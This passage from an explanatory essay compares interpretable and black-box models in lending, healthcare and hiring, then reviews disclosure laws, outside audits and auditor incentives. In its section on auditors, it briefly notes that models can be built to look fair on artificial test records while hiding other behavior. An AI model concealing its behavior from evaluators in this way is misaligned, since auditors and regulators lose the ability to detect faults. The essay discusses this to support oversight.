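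A second objection is that applicants will game a published rule. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so people who try to raise it will become better borrowers. This is true of late payments, which applicants avoid by paying on time, but not of the share of available credit in use, which they can lower by asking for a higher limit. The lender could replace that feature with one that is harder to manipulate, though the score might then be less accurate. Rudin's reply is weaker for fraud detection, because criminals would study a published rule to get around it.

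### Images and language

Short rules do not work on pixels, so for images Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. To identify a sparrow, it might match the bird's head and throat with those in training photographs and add up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from. A person can check the matches and the final sum, but nobody can interpret how the network computes similarity.

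Heatmaps provide even less information. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the heatmap explaining the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". The heatmaps show which parts of the image the network used, but not why it assigned one label rather than the other.

No interpretable model yet matches the leading systems at open-ended language work. Even Steerling-8B, which is only partly interpretable, is far weaker. An organization that needs a capable chatbot must therefore use a documented black box or do without a chatbot.

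The lender could still make the decision with the points card and use the language model to list late payments in an applicant's bank statements. The applicant would confirm the list before the lender applied the card. She could correct a mistake even though she could not follow how the model had produced the list.

### Choosing between them

| Consideration | Points toward an interpretable model | Points toward a documented black box |
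|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A hidden fault could cost people their liberty, health or livelihood | Errors are cheap to reverse, or higher accuracy would prevent serious harm |
| Type of data | Tables of meaningful facts | Images, sound or free text |
| Need to contest single decisions | People can check the facts about themselves and challenge the result | The person has no facts to correct, or an expert can check each case directly |
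| Accuracy gap | Small enough to be due to chance, or outweighed by other benefits | Large, and measured on the outcome that matters |
| Quality of testing | Only the developer has tested the model, or only on past records | Independent researchers have tested it on new cases where people will use it |

High stakes make both hidden faults and lower accuracy more harmful, so they cannot settle the choice alone and matter most in combination with the other conditions. The case for an interpretable model is strong for reoffending scores, because the facts fit in a table, defendants need to challenge mistakes, and simple rules are as accurate as COMPAS. A hospital looking for tumors on scans has good reason to choose a black box if independent tests show that it finds more of them and radiologists review every scan.

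The lender cannot know the accuracy gap until it has built both kinds of model. Rudin suggests that regulators might forbid black boxes for certain decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. It is easier to apply because nobody has to define "equally accurate". If a black box made 30 fewer errors than the points card on 10,000 test records, and the two disagreed about 400 applicants, chance could easily explain the gap.

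Test results also don't account for later corrections. Suppose the points card makes 830 errors and a black box makes 770, and that 100 of the card's errors are refusals of people who would repay, caused by wrong entries. If more than 60 of those people found the mistake on their score sheets and had it corrected, the card would end up with fewer errors than the black box had in the test. That is a lot to expect, because they may not have the time or confidence to complain. The lender could also correct some of the black box's errors by sending applicants the facts it had used so that they could report mistakes.

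A hospital would have good reason to prefer the second version of Epic's sepsis model, a black box, to the older formula if the new version also did better on the hospital's own patients. But Epic changed more than the type of model, so that result wouldn't show that the hospital needs a black box. To find out, the hospital would have to compare the new version with an interpretable model trained just as carefully on the same label.

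### Why a readable model still needs documents

If the lender uses the points card, anyone can see that a late payment adds 2 points, but not where the lender got its records of late payments or how often they are wrong. The datasheet should describe the source of the late-payment records and any checks on them, along with the other limits of the loan records.

The model card should report how often the points card refuses good borrowers in each group. A reader may suspect that the point for verified income disadvantages self-employed people, who often find it harder to document theirs, but only test results can show how many good borrowers the lender loses this way. The model card should also list the types of loan the lender has tested the points on, because the four lines would look just as reasonable on a mortgage application.

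The documents also help people who would not think to check a score sheet. The bureau might wrongly record a late payment for 1% of applicants. The woman who found her own error can get her loan, but her score sheet does not show her or the lender that other applicants have the same error. The lender has to check a sample of the bureau's records to estimate the error rate, then report it in the datasheet.

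## Who can use this information to hold developers to account?

If the lender reports in its datasheet that 1% of applicants have a late payment recorded in error, nobody is obliged to fix the errors. For disclosure to have consequences, a company has to publish the information, an outsider has to be able to check it, and someone with power over the company has to act. Bovens's definition of accountability requires that last step. Several laws now require disclosure, and they differ mainly in who receives the information.

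| Law | What the company must disclose | Who receives it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit laws | The main reasons for a refusal | The applicant | In force |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | How an automated decision used a person's data | The person, or a regulator or court if the company claims trade secrecy | In force |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A summary of training content, and technical documentation | The public gets the summary, and regulators can demand the rest | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
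| California's AB 2013 | A summary of training datasets | The public | Took effect in January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Documents on the system's logic, data and accuracy | Regulators, and in part the businesses that use the system | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US health-IT rule | 31 facts about a predictive tool | Hospitals and clinicians who use the software | Applied from January 2025, but the issuing office proposed repeal in December 2025 |

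### Reasons for a single decision

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled people refused credit to the specific main reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender cannot just tell an applicant that she missed the qualifying score. If the lender used a scoring formula, the reasons must be factors that the formula scored. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. It also lets the lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against her, so "length of credit history" would be enough.

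The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives a rejected loan applicant a way to check the lender's reasons. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any mistakes, which the bureau must usually investigate within 30 days. If the bureau had mixed up her file with someone else's and listed a late payment that wasn't hers, she could dispute it without ever seeing the lender's formula. But the lender's letter has to mention the late payment, and a lender that uses a neural network and picks its reasons with Shapley values may leave it out.

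The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this means in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused a customer because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

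According to the CJEU's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

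The lender in our example could probably comply by sending an applicant the score sheet from its points card, but not by sending her its logistic regression formula. A letter that mentioned only her credit use would not be enough, because she must also be able to learn that the lender counted a late payment.

The court also limited claims of trade secrecy. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which balances the company's interests against the customer's. A judge may therefore examine weights that the customer never sees. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

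Using this right can take a long time. After an Austrian court decided that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, the customer had to go back to court to find out what information the company must give her. Few people would do that over €10 a month. Neither American nor European law on individual decisions entitles an applicant to the model's error rates for people like her.

### Summaries of training data

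The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these developers must publish a summary of their training content using an official template. The summary should help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. In the template, developers list the web domains from which they collected the most content, generally the top 10%. A newspaper that found its website listed could take the developer to court.

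In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assessed the public summaries that developers had published. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) graded 38 of the 39 summaries it found. Most got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The researchers thought another 20 models should have had summaries, which would mean about a third were missing. The count of missing summaries was preliminary, and the grades depend on the researchers' reading of the law.

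Some of the faults are matters of fact. No developer named the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl but did not give the version. Each version contains different pages, so a newspaper could not look up whether its articles were included. Some developers wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, without saying whether they did. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it might not need a separate one if Sol is built on Luna.

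The European AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models and require corrections, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WSGR. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

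GRIP, a compliance news service, reports that the EU AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 developers. The requests concerned security, however, and Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* notes that they are not public findings of wrongdoing. The office may also be too small for the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

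California's AB 2013 requires similar disclosures for generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. Developers must describe the sources or owners of their datasets, the approximate number of data points, how they cleaned the data and when they collected it. They must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. The law sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably rely on the state's general law against unfair business practices. In a lawsuit filed in December 2025, xAI argued that the required disclosures would reveal trade secrets.

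Copyright holders benefit most from both laws, because they can recognize their own work and have lawyers to pursue a claim. Someone whose résumé is in the data would struggle to find out, because a developer can answer the question about personal information with just "yes", which is no more useful than the vague warning in DataComp's datasheet.

### Documents for regulators and buyers

The AI Act has stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk, which include credit scoring that can deny people a loan, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page explains. A developer of such a system must write technical documentation that covers all three kinds of transparency:

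- **Rule:** the general logic of the system and what it is designed to optimize
- **Data:** "datasheets" (the law uses that word) on where the training data came from and how the developer selected, labeled and cleaned it
- **Performance:** the system's overall accuracy and its accuracy for specific groups of people it is meant for

A regulator would have learned that the hospital software predicted cost if the developer had answered honestly about what it optimized. Regulators can also demand the training and test data and, in limited circumstances, the source code. A bank that buys a system gets instructions for use, which must include results for specific groups where appropriate. An applicant receives none of these documents. If she is refused, she may have a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but only if the system is classified as high-risk.

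These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed the rules for credit assessment and hiring systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the rules for products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review. One reason was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard only in October 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amending law also simplified documentation for smaller firms. A European lender that adopts a model in December 2026 can therefore use it for a year before the act requires anyone to document the model's accuracy by group.

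Under the EU AI Act, nobody outside the company will have to check a credit-scoring model before it goes on sale. In *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) expected that the draft law would let most developers assess their own systems, and the final act lets developers of credit-scoring systems do so. Regulators may examine the developer's documents later.

The amendment also removes one obstacle to testing. Lenders may be unable to compare ethnic groups because privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets more organizations use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only where strictly necessary. The original act allowed only developers of high-risk systems to do this. The amendment extends the permission to businesses that use those systems,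 and to developers and users of other AI.

#### The American health-IT rule

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but in 2024 a federal health office issued a rule that required something close to a model card. Suppliers of certified medical-records software, such as Epic, had to show hospitals 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied. These included its intended use, the groups represented in its training data, how the supplier had assessed fairness, and any results from tests on outside data. For some items, including outside tests, a supplier could state that no information was available.

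The hospital using Epic's sepsis model could have learned from such a list how the company defined sepsis, or at least noticed that no outside test existed. Hospitals are well placed to use this information because they can compare products and refuse to buy one, but patients do not receive it. In December 2025 the same office proposed repealing the requirement as part of a large cut in regulation. Hospitals are entitled to this information only if the repeal has not taken effect, so a careful buyer would write the same demands into its contract.

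### Does publishing results change what companies do?

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested what happened after Gender Shades named Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and reported their face-analysis errors. In August 2018 they ran the same 1,270 photographs through the three companies' updated software. They also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows error rates in labeling faces as female or male.

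| | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions of their software within seven months. Microsoft's errors on the roughly 270 darker-skinned women fell from about 56 to about 4. Amazon, which the first audit had not named, had software that was about as bad for this group in 2018 as IBM's and Face++'s had been the year before, which suggests that the improvement was not industry-wide.

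The comparison is weaker than a controlled experiment. Without 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can calculate how much they improved over the same period. The comparison covers only five companies, and the three in the first audit might have improved anyway. Those three also knew what kind of photographs the researchers had used, so some of the gain could have come from preparing for that test. But the improvements were large and fast, and they were greatest for the group the audit had focused on.

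The researchers had no legal power over the companies, but their result was precise and anyone could understand it, the press covered it, and the companies' customers might go elsewhere. Amazon and Kairos could have tested their own software after Gender Shades appeared, yet it still had large gaps months later. Naming a company may therefore do more than publishing a general warning to its industry.

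#### New York City's hiring audits

New York City tried to make audits routine. Its Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool each year, publish a summary and notify applicants. For tools that select people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

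impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

For the lender's model, the measure would divide group B's approval rate of 50% by group A's 75%, giving 0.67. American agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination. But 75% of group A and 60% of group B repaid, so a model that made no mistakes would have a ratio of 0.80. Because the ratio combines the model's errors with differences in repayment, a reader could not tell from it that the model wrongly refuses 25% of good borrowers in group B.

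For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from only 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to applicants from 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so someone who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

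The city did little to check whether companies were complying. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible agency received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants who see no notice have no reason to suspect that software screened them out.

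Local Law 144 also gives employers a reason not to publish their impact ratios. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day can count as a separate violation. An employer that publishes a low ratio may give evidence to people who want to sue it for discrimination. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without breaking the law.

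### What outside auditors add

After Gender Shades, IBM announced that its new software misclassified about 3.5% of darker-skinned women in its own set of similar photographs. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0% for the same group. Different photographs and settings may explain much of the difference, but without an outside test, customers would have seen only the lower figure. There was a similar gap between Epic's results for its sepsis model and a hospital's.

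Lohachab, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, designed a medical model card that would make such gaps visible by separating the developer's claims from evaluated results. Their example card lists a claimed AUC of 0.78, while the evaluated result is still pending. A blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, logs each version of the card and the role of whoever approved it. A hospital could therefore detect a changed figure, but it would still need an independent test to check whether the original was right.

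The access an auditor needs depends on the fault they are looking for. Raji and Buolamwini only had to send photographs to software already on sale, because they knew the people's sex and had labels for their skin type. An outsider could not test the lender's model this way. Even if they could submit invented applications, they would not know which applicants would have repaid. The auditor would need records of the lender's past loans and their outcomes.

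Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should often get more than the ability to query a model. With the weights, auditors can search directly for hidden behavior. This matters because Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can build a model that looks fair on artificial test records. Auditors also need training data, design documents and the results of internal tests. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the racial gap to the cost label because they knew what the software predicted and had the patients' medical records. The lender could grant this access in a secure room to keep its formula and its customers' files private.

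Sometimes an investigator with full access clears a company. In 2019 customers complained that the Apple Card gave women much lower credit limits than their husbands. They could not have settled the matter by comparing limits with their spouses. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticized the way the card's providers had explained their decisions.

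#### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. The best evidence of this comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a pollution limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

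Pollution is easier to measure than fairness, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI. The experiment also changed several things at once, but an AI regulator could copy all of these changes by choosing auditors itself, charging companies a standard fee and repeating a sample of the tests.

#### The audits promised to the White House

In September 2026, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House on the safety of their most advanced models. They accepted deadlines in December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its own outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have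 an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same date.

The auditors will assess whether a company's own controls work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists what those controls should monitor: the models' capabilities and alignment, whether models break into computer systems, and risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. The list does not cover error rates for different groups of people.

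The audits could catch a developer that describes safeguards it hasn't put in place, which readers of a system card cannot do. But the auditors report to a board committee at the company that hired them. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, although President Trump called it morally binding. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with auditors.

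### Can disclosure replace stronger rules?

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that lawmakers choose disclosure too readily because it costs the government little, provokes less opposition than a ban or a minimum standard, and lets politicians show that they have responded to a problem. New York's hiring law fits this description. The city could have prohibited tools with unexplained gaps, but it required employers to publish the gaps instead, and most have published nothing.

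Disclosure can also move blame from the people who build a model to the people who use it. If a vendor's model card rules out mortgage lending, the vendor can blame any bank that uses the model for that purpose, even if the vendor's own sales staff knew the bank's plans. Epic answered criticism of its sepsis model partly by saying that hospitals were supposed to tune it. A loan applicant has even less control than a hospital because she did not choose the model, so telling her about its weaknesses does not make her responsible for them.

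People may even behave worse after they disclose a conflict of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had volunteers estimate the value of coins in jars with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. They suggested about $20 on average when volunteers didn't know this, and about $24 when they did. The volunteers' own estimates also rose, from about $17 to $18. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough. Nobody has shown that model cards have this effect on developers, but the possibility is a reason to judge a disclosure law by what companies do afterwards.

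The main reply is that officials need records to enforce stronger rules. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. She alleged that it had failed to test its models for unfair results and had sent applicants inaccurate reasons for refusals. One model had used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The settlement requires the company to test its models, document the results and report to her office, which can use those records to take the company back to court.

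Documents also allow regulators to punish false statements. Under the AI Act, a company that gives regulators misleading information can face a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. Regulators have to specify the figures they want, because they can punish a false claim if it is definite, such as a 10% error rate for group B, but not a warning that results "may vary".

A minimum standard would need even better records than a disclosure law. Suppose a regulator barred lenders from refusing good borrowers in one group at a rate more than 10 percentage points above the rate in another. The lender's measured gap is 15 points, but the test included only 60 people from group B who repaid, so the plausible range runs from about 4 to 26 points. The regulator could not be confident that the lender had broken the rule unless it could also make the lender test more people.
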